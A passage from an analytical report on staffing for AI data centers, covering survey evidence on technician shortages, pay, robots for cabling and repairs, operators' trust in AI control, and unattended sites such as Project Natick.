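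Bad labels can send a technician to the wrong machine. Someone who has never seen the rack relies almost entirely on the label and the written instructions, and unplugging the wrong cable adds a second fault to the first. Customers control only some of the labels. At Digital Realty's sites, the colocation company labels the ports that connect to other customers' equipment, and HPE's terms forbid customers to add their own labels. If the customer's records use different names from the labels, the instructions may make no sense to the technician on site. STACK and Equinix both sell inventory audits, and STACK will also check labels, but an audit helps only if the customer orders it before something breaks.

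Technicians are most likely to be in short supply when many customers need help at once, because those customers may all be counting on the same few people as backup. According to its *Scheduling Options*, Equinix withdraws standard scheduling at data centers with unusually high demand or a service disruption. Customers can request expedited work, but Equinix can do it only if a technician is free.

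Specialists who cover several sites are a similar weak point. Suppose one engineer covers ten sites, and each needs the engineer for a full day 20 times a year. If the faults are unrelated, two or more sites will need the engineer on the same day about one day in ten. A heat wave or a bad firmware update could make all ten need the engineer at once. A site that can't wait has to employ its own specialists.

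## What surveys show about staff shortages

More than half of data center operators have trouble finding qualified people, and the share rose in 2026. Pay data and job advertisements also suggest that some workers, especially electricians, are scarce. None of this evidence shows that understaffing has reduced the output of a running AI cluster, though most of the surveys didn't cover that question.

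### What operators told the Uptime Institute

The most widely repeated figures come from two Uptime surveys. Donnellan and colleagues surveyed more than 800 data center owners and operators online in April and May 2026. Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) reports on a staffing-only survey that 864 people answered between July and September 2025. Many respondents skipped questions, so the samples below are smaller.

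| What Uptime asked about | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty finding qualified candidates | 607 in 2026, 650 in 2025 | 53 percent, up from 46 |
| Difficulty keeping staff | 607 in 2026, 650 in 2025 | 33 percent in both years |
| No difficulty with either | 607 in 2026, 650 in 2025 | 31 percent, down from 35 |
| Skills gap in electrical work | 572 in 2026 | 38 percent, up from 25 in 2023 |
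| Skills gap in junior and mid-level operations | 572 in 2026 | 38 percent |
| Skills gap in operations management | 572 in 2026 | 35 percent |
| Skills gap in mechanical work | 572 in 2026 | 34 percent |
| Hiring as one of the two greatest challenges | 318 in 2025 | 37 percent |
| Delays or disruption from shortages at customers' data centers | 253 in 2025 | about two-thirds |

The rise from 46 to 53 percent is probably not due to chance alone. If both groups were random samples, the true increase would most likely be between 1.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

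In 2026, 28 percent of operators had lost staff to competitors and 10 percent had lost staff to employers outside the industry. These are shares of operators, so an operator that lost one technician counts as much as one that lost fifty. Network World's *Data center poaching adds to staffing crisis* (2026) misreads the previous year's result as competitors hiring away roughly 25 percent of staff. It also adds two overlapping answers and reports that 37 percent of operators had trouble retaining staff, when the correct total was 33 percent.

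Junior and mid-level operators leave most often. In the 2025 survey, 44 percent of colocation companies put them among the jobs with the highest turnover, compared with 27 percent of enterprises (companies that run data centers for their own use). About half of the colocation companies and just over a quarter of the enterprises said that the people who left had typically stayed less than three years. These answers are managers' impressions, and they don't give the percentage of staff who leave each year, which is the most useful number for planning.

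The question about delays comes closest to measuring harm. About two-thirds of respondents reported at least minor trouble, though only 6 percent called it major. But Uptime asked about shortages in "your customers' data centers", so the respondents were apparently suppliers and consultants. An equipment maker would report trouble if a delivery sat in a warehouse because the customer had nobody to install it. Such a delay is a real problem, but it doesn't mean that any computers stopped running.

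### Who answers these surveys

Participation in the survey is voluntary, and people with hiring trouble may be more willing to answer questions about it. Uptime also sells training and certification, so it has some commercial interest in the subject. Much the same biases probably applied in both years, so the change between them is more reliable than either year's figure.

Few respondents run anything like a frontier cluster. About 3 percent, or roughly 20 of 679, said their most common rack drew more than 50 kW, and 76 percent had no rack of 30 kW or more. The surveys therefore don't show whether a gigawatt campus might find hiring easier because its owner can pay more, or harder because it needs a thousand people in a small town.

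Data center operators reported less concern about staffing than about some other problems. About 26 percent said their managers were very concerned about a lack of qualified staff, compared with 38 percent for costs and about 35 percent each for power availability and forecasting future capacity needs.

A company can struggle to hire and still have nearly every job filled. If 15 percent of the reference site's 1,000 workers left each year and each replacement took two months to find, about 25 jobs, or 2.5 percent, would be empty at any time. If a quarter left each year and replacements took four months, about 83 would be empty. That would be unpleasant, but the operator has good reason to employ more people than it strictly needs.

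Losing a few people affects small specialist teams more. A site with two high-voltage electricians on every shift employs about ten of them. If two leave, the other eight must work 25 percent more hours to cover the same shifts, which is more than twice the overtime Van Loo considers acceptable. The site could then be in difficulty even with 99.8 percent of all its jobs filled.

### How long vacancies stay open

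*US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, December 2026) reported that half of technician jobs were advertised for over a month. A month may not be a long time to fill these jobs. KORE1's *How to Hire a Data Center Technician*, a recruiter's guide, considers a search successful if it takes 30 days and stalled if it takes more than 60. Area Development's *Five Strategies to Tackle the Data Center Talent Shortage* (2024) says that data center jobs often take at least two months to fill.

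The meaning also depends on how the advertisements are counted. If half of all completed searches took more than a month, the typical search took a month. But if half of the advertisements online on a given day had already been up for more than a month, the typical search would take two months, assuming all searches took equally long. A snapshot can also include advertisements that large employers leave up permanently because they are always hiring. The ten largest technology companies account for 71 percent of US data center job postings in 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, so a few companies' habits could change the result substantially.

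Engineers seem harder to find than technicians. *340,000 Empty Desks*, a blog post by the data center equipment installer Introl, reports that vacancies for mechanical, electrical and plumbing engineers take an average of 4.2 months to fill. These engineers mostly design and oversee building systems, so a shortage of them would delay a new hall more than it would affect one already running.

Area Development also repeats a claim that only 15 percent of applicants meet the minimum qualifications. This does not necessarily mean there is a shortage, because at that rate an employer with 20 applicants would have three qualified people to choose from.

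### Retirement, growth and government counts

Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire over the next decade (Cawley, 2026, *Almost a quarter of data center staff could retire*). This is about the normal rate, since a quarter of any workforce retires every ten years if people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread. At the reference site, it would mean replacing about 25 people a year. The loss of experience is more serious, because the people who retire may be the only ones who know, for example, why a particular valve has to stay half open.

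Growth creates far more openings than retirement does, so it will be the main cause of any technician shortage. Deloitte expects US data center power demand to rise from 47 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 176 gigawatts in 2035. At one worker per megawatt, operators would need about 129,000 more people over the decade, while replacing a quarter of the existing workforce would take only about 12,000.

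Government figures suggest that employers have been able to hire on a large scale. Introl cites a Census Bureau count in which US data center employment rose 64 percent, from about 306,000 in 2016 to more than 501,000 in 2023. Most of those people probably don't look after buildings or hardware, since 47 gigawatts would need only 47,000 workers at one per MW. The count presumably covers a whole industry, including software and office staff. It includes only filled jobs, so it doesn't measure vacancies.

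The 340,000 unfilled jobs in Introl's title are very unlikely to be jobs operating U.S. data centers, because at one worker per MW, 340,000 people could run seven times the country's 2025 data center capacity.

### Whether pay shows a shortage

If qualified workers are scarce, employers should be bidding up their pay, and to some extent they are. Indeed Hiring Lab compared job postings that mention data centers with others in the same field. For installation and maintenance jobs paid by the hour, the data center postings offered 42 percent more, or about $10 an hour more. For jobs advertised with an annual salary, the premium was 12 percent.

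The hourly premium implies pay of about $34 an hour, or $70,000 for a full year. This is close to the $71,000 Glassdoor median for data center technicians cited in *This talent CEO says laid-off tech workers are ignoring a $300K* (Angelo, 2026). Fierce Network gives a range of $45,000 to $145,000, depending on experience, location and certifications.

Some of the premium probably compensates people for unpleasant conditions. In a second analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab found that ads for IT support jobs at data centers were nearly 40 times as likely to mention night work as other IT support ads. About 26 percent of all data center postings called for up to 50 percent travel, compared with less than 1 percent of comparable jobs elsewhere. If a technician earns an extra $10 an hour for working nights far from home, the difference may be due entirely to those conditions and not to a shortage.

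Indeed counts any posting with "data center" in the text, so its totals include some unrelated jobs. The totals also don't measure what people actually earn or how many qualified candidates turned the jobs down.

### The case for a real shortage

Employers already pay more, yet a larger share of them now have trouble hiring. Per Scholas' *The Data Center Staffing Crisis* argues that the industry has pushed harder on hiring and pay without removing the constraint. Per Scholas, a nonprofit, trains workers for these employers, so it has a stake in training being the answer. But its argument is sound for jobs that take years to learn. A higher wage can bring in an electrician from another site this month, while a new apprentice usually needs four or five years to qualify.

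There is also no large unused supply of experienced workers in related industries. Kalser (2026), in *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*, reports that the staffing company Kelly Services advises employers to recruit from telecommunications and utilities. But Deloitte's analysis of job postings from 2023 through 2025 shows that power companies and data center developers need many of the same engineers, technicians and plant operators. Hiring a utility's line workers may therefore solve a data center's shortage but weaken the grid it depends on.

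Poaching has a similar limit. It helps the company that wins, but the industry as a whole has no more technicians afterwards.

### The case that employers could fix it

Many technician jobs don't require scarce qualifications. Oracle's *What is a data center and what careers does it offer?* says applicants don't need a four-year degree or data center experience, and that some of the company's best technicians came from retail. Bill Kleyman of the trade conference Data Center World told Rumage that many people enter the industry through certifications, apprenticeships or the military. If retail workers can learn the job, a lasting shortage of beginners is largely due to a failure to recruit and train them.

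Searches for data center jobs have roughly quadrupled since 2024, while postings have a little more than doubled, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Not everyone who searches will apply or be qualified, but employers have a larger pool of people to train than they did two years ago. Employers also rarely advertise signing bonuses, which suggests they aren't desperate to fill posts immediately.

Location is a large part of the problem. About 55 percent of applications for data center jobs come from the local area. The share is 68 percent in Washington, D.C., but only 7 percent around Washington Court House, a small town in Ohio. A company that builds where land and power are cheap may find "no qualified candidates" because none have ever lived there, so it has to persuade people to move.

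Employers have been slow to widen their search. Donnellan and colleagues report little growth in formal mentoring programs, and 74 percent of respondents said women made up around 10 percent of their data center staff. Mentoring alone won't keep people, since colocation companies offer it more often than enterprises do but still have more trouble keeping junior staff.

Each case seems right, but for different jobs. Experienced electricians and controls staff are scarce in the sense that higher pay can't produce many more of them for several years. An employer willing to pay, relocate and train people could probably solve most of its shortage of junior hardware technicians in months.

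### Building trades and operating staff

Many of the largest shortage figures are about construction. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) cites a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene were moving to sites that paid at least three times as much. It also cites a trade association's estimate that the US construction industry as a whole needed 349,000 more workers in 2026. Data centers made up about 2.3 percent of US construction spending in April 2026, according to LinkUp's *Where AI is growing labor demand*. A proportional share of the shortage would be about 8,000 workers, although a fast-growing sector probably needs more than that.

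The "hundreds of thousands" of open jobs in *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs* (Fore, 2026) are likewise for skilled trades across the country, including plumbers and electricians who may never work on a data center.

Growth rates can also mislead when the starting number is small. LinkUp found that job listings for data center electricians had risen more than tenfold since 2023, but only from around 15 to roughly 200. Many builders probably find electricians through contractors and unions, so the listings miss most of the hiring. Demand for electricians has grown much more slowly across the whole economy. The staffing company Randstad analyzed more than 50 million job postings and found that listings for electricians rose 18 percent from late 2022, compared with 67 percent for heating and cooling engineers (Fortune, 2026).

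Much of the training money is going to the building trades. Fierce Network reports that Meta, Google and the investment company BlackRock have together pledged more than $265 million to train electricians, carpenters and others to build AI data centers. Meta also runs a free four-week course for fiber technicians, but it sends graduates to contractors that staff its construction sites. Graduates who stay when construction ends could use those skills to repair network links.

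Some programs train operating staff. Equinix's *The Heartbeat of the Digital World Runs on People* (2026) describes a coalition formed to shape and fund courses for data center technicians. The company's foundation set it up with Generation, a nonprofit that trains unemployed young people. Oracle trains newcomers on the job. Even modest programs could help, because the reference site needs only about 50 to 75 people for all its computer and network repairs.

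A shortage of construction electricians can also make it harder for data center operators to hire. Builders and operators both want people who can work safely on switchgear, and a builder in a hurry may pay more than an operator. This could explain why Uptime's respondents report a growing electrical skills gap even though most of them run ordinary data centers. Donnellan and colleagues link the gap to the construction of very large sites.

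### Has a running cluster lost output?

The clearest harm so far is slower construction. Killian (2026), in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*, warns that a lack of skilled labor could slow the deployment of new AI data centers despite billions in funding. Construction delays leave owners with less computing capacity than they planned, but don't reduce the output of clusters already running.

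Outages haven't become more common as hiring has become harder. Donnellan and colleagues found that 47 percent of respondents had an outage in the past three years, down from 50 percent in 2025 and 74 percent in 2020. This is weak evidence that shortages do no harm, because better equipment could have offset their effect. The survey's list of primary causes also has no category for staffing, so it can't show whether shortages contributed to outages.

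The closest case is still the 2023 outage in Sydney, but that happened at a conventional data center, and Microsoft didn't blame the size of the crew in its final review.

Outsiders could easily miss a staff shortage at an AI cluster. If vacancies at the reference site lengthened the wait for a tray repair from three days to ten, about 1,800 GPUs would be idle instead of 540, still only 0.3 percent of the total. If the crew were permanently too small and could repair only four of every five failed trays, the backlog would grow by nine trays a day, and after a year about 13,000 GPUs, or 2.4 percent, would be out of service. The operator would see either problem in its repair queue but would have little reason to tell anyone else.

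## Which tasks robots and software can take over

Robots already move racks and take inventory at several of Meta's data centers. Robots that swap cables and reseat parts are still in supervised trials, and robots that can replace liquid-cooled trays, which takes more hours than any other repair, are further off. Software already diagnoses most hardware faults, but few operators would let AI reconfigure their power or cooling equipment. At the reference site, robots that handled most network repairs would do the work of roughly eight full-time employees out of about 1,000.

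### How far each task has come

Hong and colleagues adapt a scale for self-driving cars to data center work. At Level 0, people do everything by hand. At Level 1, a technician operates a device that helps with the job. At Level 2, a machine does one specialized task while a person supervises it or steers it remotely. At Level 3, a machine completes whole jobs with little supervision. At Level 4, machines do every repair in the building, and people don't need to enter the halls.

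In 2024 the Microsoft team was working on robots between Levels 2 and 3, and it expected the later levels to be easier once Level 2 worked. That may be optimistic, since Meta's cabling robots still needed supervision after more than a year of trials.

| Task | What a machine has to do | Furthest stage so far |
|---|---|---|
| Moving racks | Pick up a rack and follow a clear route | Routine use at several Meta sites |
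| Taking inventory | Drive along the aisles and identify equipment | Routine use at several Meta sites, with help from people |
| Inspection rounds | Read lights and temperatures, and notice anything odd | Month-long test in a working data center |
| Pressing power buttons | Find one button and press it | Simple device in use at Meta, robotic arm in trial |
| Reseating parts | Pull a part out and push it back without disturbing its neighbors | Supervised trial |
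| Swapping cables | Pick the right cable, reach it, unplug it and plug in another | Supervised trial |
| Cleaning fiber | Separate the connector, then inspect and clean each fiber | Prototype |
| Replacing trays | Unplug, slide out, drain and carry a heavy computer | Long-term aim at Microsoft |
| Opening coolant connections | Break and remake a seal, and detect a drip | Outside Meta's reported trials |
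| High-voltage repair | Confirm that a circuit is dead, then rebuild part of it | Outside Meta's reported trials |

### Moving racks, counting stock and making rounds

Moving a rack takes strength but little dexterity, because the floor is flat, the route is known, and the rack is a large box of standard size. In 2023, Meta demonstrated motorized carts that carry loaded racks weighing up to 1,500 kg, partly to spare staff from injuries, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. Novara Media reports that these "tugger" robots are now in use at Meta sites in Iowa and Virginia. They mostly help the crews who install and remove equipment, because a rack seldom moves between installation and removal.

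Meta's inventory robots are also in regular use, though they have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor. Meta is testing whether they can find failed equipment, but their grayscale cameras can't distinguish green indicator lights from red ones, a problem that color cameras would presumably solve.

An older test shows that a robot can read status lights. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (Xie and Li, 2023) describes a wheeled robot that inspected a data center with 140 racks every day for a month. It raised its ordinary and thermal cameras as high as 2.4 meters and measured humidity, noise and air quality. A typical round covered 114 stops in about 70 minutes. People checked the video afterwards and found that the robot had read the status lights correctly up to 99 percent of the time.

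That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because faults are rare. One of the robot's reports lists 3,648 normal results and three warning lights. If 1 percent of those results were wrong, the report would contain about 36 errors, far more than the three warnings. An operator would want to know how many errors were false alarms and how many were missed faults.

At the same 37 seconds per stop, one robot would take 79 hours to visit each of the reference site's 7,700 racks once. The robot runs for about six hours on a full battery and recharges from 40 to 100 percent in one hour, so it could work nearly 19 hours a day. The site would therefore need five robots to visit every rack daily, or eight if each building needed its own.

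Robot inspection rounds wouldn't add much in the data halls, where software already checks each machine every few minutes. They would be more useful around pumps, chillers and switchgear, where a robot may detect a hot connection or an unusual noise before any alarm goes off. But an experienced technician on the same round can also tighten a fitting or wipe up a drip.

### What Meta is testing

Wired's August 2026 interviews with Meta workers are the fullest account so far of robots doing hands-on work in AI data centers. The technology site tbreak reported that Meta declined to comment on the specific trials.

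Meta has been testing two robots from Watney Robotics at its campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Each has two arms and works on network cabling. At the Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, Meta is testing machines from ABB that reseat components. Techstrong IT describes them as four-wheeled robots with six-axis arms, and TechRadar compares them to a scissor lift, which would let the arm reach the upper parts of a rack.

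Meta is also evaluating a Kinova Gen3 arm for turning servers off and on. It already has a simpler device for some small computers, such as Mac minis: a mechanical finger that presses the power button. Neither matters much to a frontier cluster, because operators can restart most servers remotely. An arm would help mainly when the remote controls have also failed.

The cabling and reseating robots have several practical problems:

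- They work more slowly than technicians.
- They spend time recharging, which workers complain about.
- Cables on the floor can get in their way.
- People have to open doors for some of them and move them between buildings.
- Someone has to supervise the delicate work.

Slowness is probably the least serious of these problems. Most network repairs can wait, and a robot can work through the night. If each repair took a robot two hours, ten robots working 18 hours a day could keep up with all 90 of the reference site's daily link repairs. The problem with doors can also be solved, since Xie and Li fitted theirs with a controller that the robot could operate over the network.

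A robot that one person has to watch saves no labor unless it works faster than that person. Success with ordinary network cables at Altoona also wouldn't necessarily carry over to NVIDIA's GB300 systems, the dense racks that a frontier cluster uses. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling of those systems, according to TechRepublic.

Meta hasn't published success rates or a timetable for wider use. Helen Oleynikova, who runs another robotics company, Exclaim Robotics, told Wired that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

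### Why 80 percent of a workload isn't 80 percent of the staff

One Meta worker told Wired that a successful cable-swapping robot could eventually remove up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. TechRadar turned this into a warning that robots could replace 80 percent of data center technicians, which is a much larger claim.

The worker said "some roles", presumably meaning those that are mostly cabling. A data center also employs electricians, mechanics, guards, parts handlers and people who repair servers, and a cable robot would do none of their work. At the reference site, network repairs take the time of about 18 full-time people. Removing 80 percent of that work would reduce the staff needed by 15 people, or 1.5 percent of a workforce of 1,000.

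The share could be higher at a site that is still growing, because new racks need a lot of cabling and the 18 people only do repairs. The estimate also assumes that the robot succeeds, and tbreak notes that Meta has not confirmed the figure. But the worker who gave it does the job every day and is well placed to judge how much of it is cabling. The worker now says "It's coming for us all, unfortunately", after previously thinking physical tasks were safe for a while.

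### Why cables are hard for robots

People still commonly install, route and replace cables in data centers, according to *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), which proposes standard tests for robots in such settings. An AI data center has over a million cables, which bend, tangle and hide one another. Even to clean one connector, a robot must see the port, plan a path to it and control its force so that it doesn't disturb the neighboring plugs.

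A robot first has to pick the right cable out of many that look alike. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that follows one cable through a tangle of cables of the same color, moving things aside when it can't see where the cable goes. In tests on 110 real arrangements, the system did better than earlier tracing software and general-purpose models such as ChatGPT 5.2. Data centers should have records of which port each cable uses, so they can avoid part of this problem if the records and labels are right.

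The robot then has to reach the plug. Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system for this at Microsoft, described in *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*. The system makes a 3D model of the transceivers and cables, then searches for a series of small pushes that clear a path for the gripper. They report high success rates in simulation and on real equipment.

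Plugging something in depends more on touch than on sight. In tight industrial assembly, the gap around a part can be less than 0.1 mm, and a camera may not show whether the part is jammed or properly seated. *Semantics-to-Contact* (Qiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the job in two. An AI model that handles images and text finds the socket in about two seconds, and the arm moves close to it. A second program then makes small corrections based on the forces it measures. It learned to do this on a real robot, with a person taking over whenever the robot got into trouble.

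Qiao and colleagues tested their robot on six tasks. It kept a high success rate when the background or the position of the parts changed, while other methods almost always failed if the scene looked different. This matters in a data center, where cabling varies from rack to rack. But their main camera was fixed in place and carefully calibrated, and a robot that drives between racks would have to find its position again at every stop.

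Factory work gives some idea of how often a robot fails. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports that a machine fitted a ribbon cable into its housing in 67 of 80 full attempts, or 84 percent. Most of the difficulty came before insertion. In separate tests of each stage, preparation worked in only 86 percent of trials, while insertion worked in 49 of 50 once the cable was lined up.

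Ribbon cables differ from optical fibers, so this comparison is rough. But a robot with the same success rate at the reference site would fail at about 15 of the 90 link repairs each day, and some failures might leave a port worse than before.

### Microsoft's network robots

Microsoft's researchers have built a robotic arm that handles transceivers and a separate machine that cleans connectors. The arm has a narrow gripper that slides between fiber cables, gently moves them apart and grips the transceiver's pull tab without putting pressure on the fiber itself. To clean a connector, the arm or a technician plugs the transceiver into the cleaning machine with its cable attached. The machine separates the transceiver from the cable, photographs the end of each fiber, cleans whatever is dirty and reconnects them.

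The fiber-cleaning machine finishes the whole job in a few minutes. It inspects eight fibers in under 30 seconds, which Hong and colleagues say is faster than a well-trained person. If it can't confirm that a connector is clean, it alerts a person to help. The machine could be useful well before a robot can drive itself around a hall, because a technician can carry connectors to it.

Hong and colleagues had the most trouble with crowded cables and the variety of parts. Large data centers use tens of transceiver designs. Their electrical contacts are standard, but their handles differ in shape, color and stiffness. A company that owns its hardware could require the same handle on every transceiver, which might help robots more than a better arm would. The researchers doubt that humanoid robots suit this work, since human fingers already have trouble fitting between the cables.

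Microsoft Research's team was not yet working on laying new fiber in 2024, but its *Future AI Infrastructure* now includes fiber installation among the tasks its robots perform. The team aims eventually to cover hardware from rack assembly to disposal. Microsoft has also advertised for a manager to lead a hardware robotics team, according to DCD's *Microsoft to create team dedicated to data center automation and robotics*. Google and Amazon are also exploring robots for data centers, and the three companies' projects include rack work and recycling parts, according to tbreak.

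Some companies sell robotic patch panels, cabinets in which a machine moves fiber connections. The robotic panel lets an operator reroute a connection without sending a technician, but it can't clean a dirty transceiver at the far end of the cable. Nokia Bell Labs has demonstrated a mobile robot that switches fibers and checks the new path.

### Trays, coolant and high voltage

More than half of the repair hours at the reference site go to compute trays. A robot replacing a tray would have to follow Lenovo's whole procedure, from unplugging the cables to moving the small modules into the new tray, without bending anything. Industrial robots could do each step individually, but a single machine would have to do them all in an aisle built for people.

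Robots will probably start by swapping simpler parts, such as disks, which slide out of the front of a server and carry no coolant. Xie and Li mention a robot that Alibaba was developing to replace failed disks. The new Vera Rubin tray may also be easier for robots to handle because it has no cables to catch on.

A robot can easily disconnect a coolant line and reconnect it if nothing goes wrong, since it only has to pull a coupling apart and later push it together until it locks. It also has to notice a worn seal or a slow drip, because the rack's leak detectors help only after coolant has escaped. A cautious operator would probably want a person nearby until a robot had made thousands of these connections without a leak.

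Machines handle high-voltage switching well, but repairs would be very difficult to automate. Motorized breakers let someone in a control room disconnect a failed feed without going near it. Repairing the feed means finding the damage, proving that the circuit is dead, grounding it and rebuilding whatever has burned. Such repairs are rare and differ from one another, so there would be little to train a robot on, and it would seldom pay for itself.

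### Software that runs the building

Control software has run pumps, fans and chillers for decades, and it can replace people without any AI. For example, Microsoft's software update after the Sydney outage should mean that the night crew no longer has to restart chillers by hand on the roof, the task that overwhelmed them.

AI can handle tasks that require prediction or judgment, such as sorting large numbers of alarms, warning that a pump is likely to fail, or adjusting a cooling temperature to save power. Donnellan and colleagues asked operators which decisions they would let a properly trained AI system make.

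| Decision | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73 percent | 71 percent |
| Predicting maintenance needs | 70 percent | 65 percent |
| Writing operating procedures | 55 percent | 55 percent |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling temperatures, within set limits | 35 percent | 31 percent |
| Staffing and shift arrangements | 21 percent | 24 percent |
| Changing the configuration of power or cooling equipment | 14 percent | 16 percent |
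| None of these | 6 percent | 9 percent |

Operators are much more willing to take AI's advice than to let it run the plant. This seems sensible, because a wrong change to the cooling can shut down a hall, whereas a false warning wastes an hour of a technician's time. So far, AI has mostly reduced reading and planning, and people still do the physical repairs, such as changing a pump that AI predicts will fail.

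About 600 operators answered each year, so most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. A larger change was in the share who expected AI to lower the risk of human error, which fell from 51 to 40 percent. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that operators have become more cautious after repeated reports of mistakes by AI systems. Few respondents have used AI built for data centers, and most run conventional sites, so the owners of frontier clusters may already allow AI to do more.

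Software also depends on accurate sensors. On average, more than 90 percent of operators were very or mostly confident in their operational data, but a program using readings from a faulty temperature sensor could cool the wrong hall.

Automation of computer fault diagnosis is more advanced, as the NVIDIA and Google systems show. These tools reduce wasted visits and the number of experts a site needs, but a person still does the repair.

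### What robots would save at the reference site

The site has about 33,000 link repairs a year, each taking a person an hour. If robots attempted 80 percent of them, took an hour per attempt, and succeeded 84 percent of the time, as the ribbon-cable machine did, they would save about 22,100 hours of human work a year.

The robots also create work. With two in each of eight buildings, there are 16 robots, and if each needs an hour a day of cleaning, repair or rescue, that adds about 5,800 hours a year. Supervision takes 26,400 hours if every working robot has its own supervisor, or a tenth of that if one person can watch ten. The table also includes two more optimistic cases. In the last one, another 16 robots also do 80 percent of the tray repairs, working as fast as a person.

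| What robots do | Repair hours saved | Supervision hours | Upkeep hours | Full-time jobs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link repairs, one supervisor per robot | 22,100 | 26,400 | 5,800 | minus 6 |
| Link repairs, one supervisor per ten robots | 22,100 | 2,600 | 5,800 | 8 |
| The same, with 98 percent success | 25,900 | 2,600 | 5,800 | 10 |
| Link and tray repairs, 98 percent success | 64,700 | 6,600 | 11,700 | 26 |

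If each robot needed its own supervisor, as in an early trial, the robots would add to the workload. The second case, a reasonable guess for a system that works fairly well, saves about 15 percent of the repair labor. The saving would be closer to 11 jobs than 8 if it included the time technicians spend on paperwork and waiting. Robots would have to handle liquid-cooled trays to save half of the repair labor, and even then the whole site would need only about 3 percent fewer people.

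Round-the-clock posts would be harder to cut. If the site keeps two hardware technicians on at night for urgent network faults, good robots might let it keep one, which would free 2.4 employees. The remaining technician would handle urgent repairs that a robot failed to complete, since a failed repair leaves a training job stopped. The electricians, mechanics and guards on the night shift would all stay.

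Robots also need people to repair them when they break. Hong and colleagues want to avoid turning data center technicians into robot technicians, and they favor small machines with shared parts because these are easier to repair. Getting robots to repair each other is harder. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), which covers sites that technicians can't easily visit, lists robots that can recover other robots among the technologies engineers still have to develop.

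A bad software update could stop all the robots at once, but most of their repairs could wait. If nobody did the 72 link repairs that the robots attempt each day, about 2,200 links, or 0.2 percent of the total, would be down after a month. Technicians would need to respond quickly only to the few faults that stop a computing job.

An operator might also keep its technicians and use robots for extra maintenance. Hong and colleagues suggest that if several links on a switch have needed reseating, a robot could reseat all the others during a quiet period. If the robot disturbed neighboring cables less than a technician does, this could make the network more reliable without cutting jobs.

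## Sites that have run with few or no people

Small data centers have run for as long as two years with nobody inside, and most large ones got through the 2020 lockdowns with reduced crews and few outages. But no company has reported running a frontier cluster unattended. A power or cooling fault that nobody was there to reset would probably stop such a cluster suddenly, well before most of its GPUs had failed.

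### Project Natick

Microsoft's Project Natick tested whether data centers could run on the seabed, where cold water would help cool them. A first trial in the Pacific lasted 105 days in 2015. In spring 2018, Microsoft's contractors lowered a sealed steel vessel the size of a shipping container to a depth of 117 feet off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Microsoft reports that the vessel held 864 servers in dry nitrogen, and its specifications list 12 racks and 240 kW of power. The company planned for the vessel to run for up to five years without maintenance.

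Engineers on land kept operating the servers remotely, and the vessel ran on power from the Orkney grid. A crew winched the vessel up on July 9, 2020, which took a full day and needed unusually calm seas.

DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives the fullest count of failures. Over 25 months and eight days, six of 855 servers failed under water, compared with eight of 135 in an ordinary data center on land. The annual failure rates were 0.33 percent under water and 2.8 percent on land, which matches Microsoft's claim that the underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. DCD counts nine fewer servers than Microsoft does, but this barely affects the result.

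The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, since about 51 of the underwater servers would have failed at the rate seen on land. Its size is much less certain because so few servers failed in each group. The true failure rate on land could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to nearly 30 times the rate underwater.

It's also unclear why the underwater servers did better. The two groups had the same components, according to AIwire (2020), but the underwater servers had nitrogen instead of air, steadier temperatures, and no people to bump into them. Microsoft's team suspected mainly the nitrogen and the absence of people, but the experiment changed all these conditions at once, so it can't separate their effects. The team took air samples and sent failed servers to Microsoft's headquarters for analysis. Spencer Fowers, one of the researchers, said they still had to "figure out what exactly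 gives us this benefit".

On land, an operator can keep people out of a hall for free, but filling the hall with nitrogen costs money. It also makes every repair dangerous, because a technician who breathed the nitrogen would suffocate.

In 2024, Microsoft confirmed that the project was over. Noelle Walsh, who ran its data center division, told DCD that "it worked" and that the company would apply the lessons elsewhere, but gave no clear reason for stopping. Size may have been one reason, since the reference site would need about 4,200 vessels of 240 kW each. Asked whether Microsoft might now build data centers without people, Walsh said "we need people" and that the company was looking at robots mainly because new servers are so heavy.

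Natick is good evidence that ordinary servers can run for two years without hands-on maintenance. The plan for a full-scale version was to leave failed servers switched off and replace all the equipment about every five years. At the underwater failure rate, fewer than 2 percent of servers would have failed by then, and even at the higher rate on land, about 13 percent would have.

An AI cluster would be much harder to run unattended. Natick's racks drew 20 kW each, less than a sixth of the power of an AI rack, and its servers didn't need to work in step with thousands of others. The trial also had only one cooling system, which kept working for two years, but one success is little evidence of how often such systems fail.

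### Commercial centers under the sea

The general manager of HiCloud, a Chinese company, claims that its undersea data center off Hainan has had "zero server failure" and needed no on-site maintenance, according to w.media's *Beneath the waves* (2025). The claim is hard to judge without knowing how many servers the site has. At Natick's rate, 300 servers would have about one failure a year, so zero is possible for a small site but would be remarkable for a large one. HiCloud also has an interest in making the claim, because it is trying to sell more of these centers.

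If something breaks, the operator has to bring in a crane barge and lift the capsule out. James Rix of the property company JLL points out that an undersea site also has no emergency generator.

HiCloud's newer center near Shanghai could be a better test for AI. *China's New Underwater Data Center Has An Unexpected Power Source* (Knapp, 2026) reports that it launched in May 2026 with about 2,000 servers and a full capacity of 24 MW. Each server would draw 12 kW at full capacity, roughly as much as an air-cooled server with eight AI chips, but little more than 1 kW, like an ordinary server, if they all run on the first phase's 2.3 MW. A few years of failure records from 2,000 AI servers that technicians cannot reach would be more informative than Natick's results, if HiCloud published them.

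### Huts and "lights-out" sites

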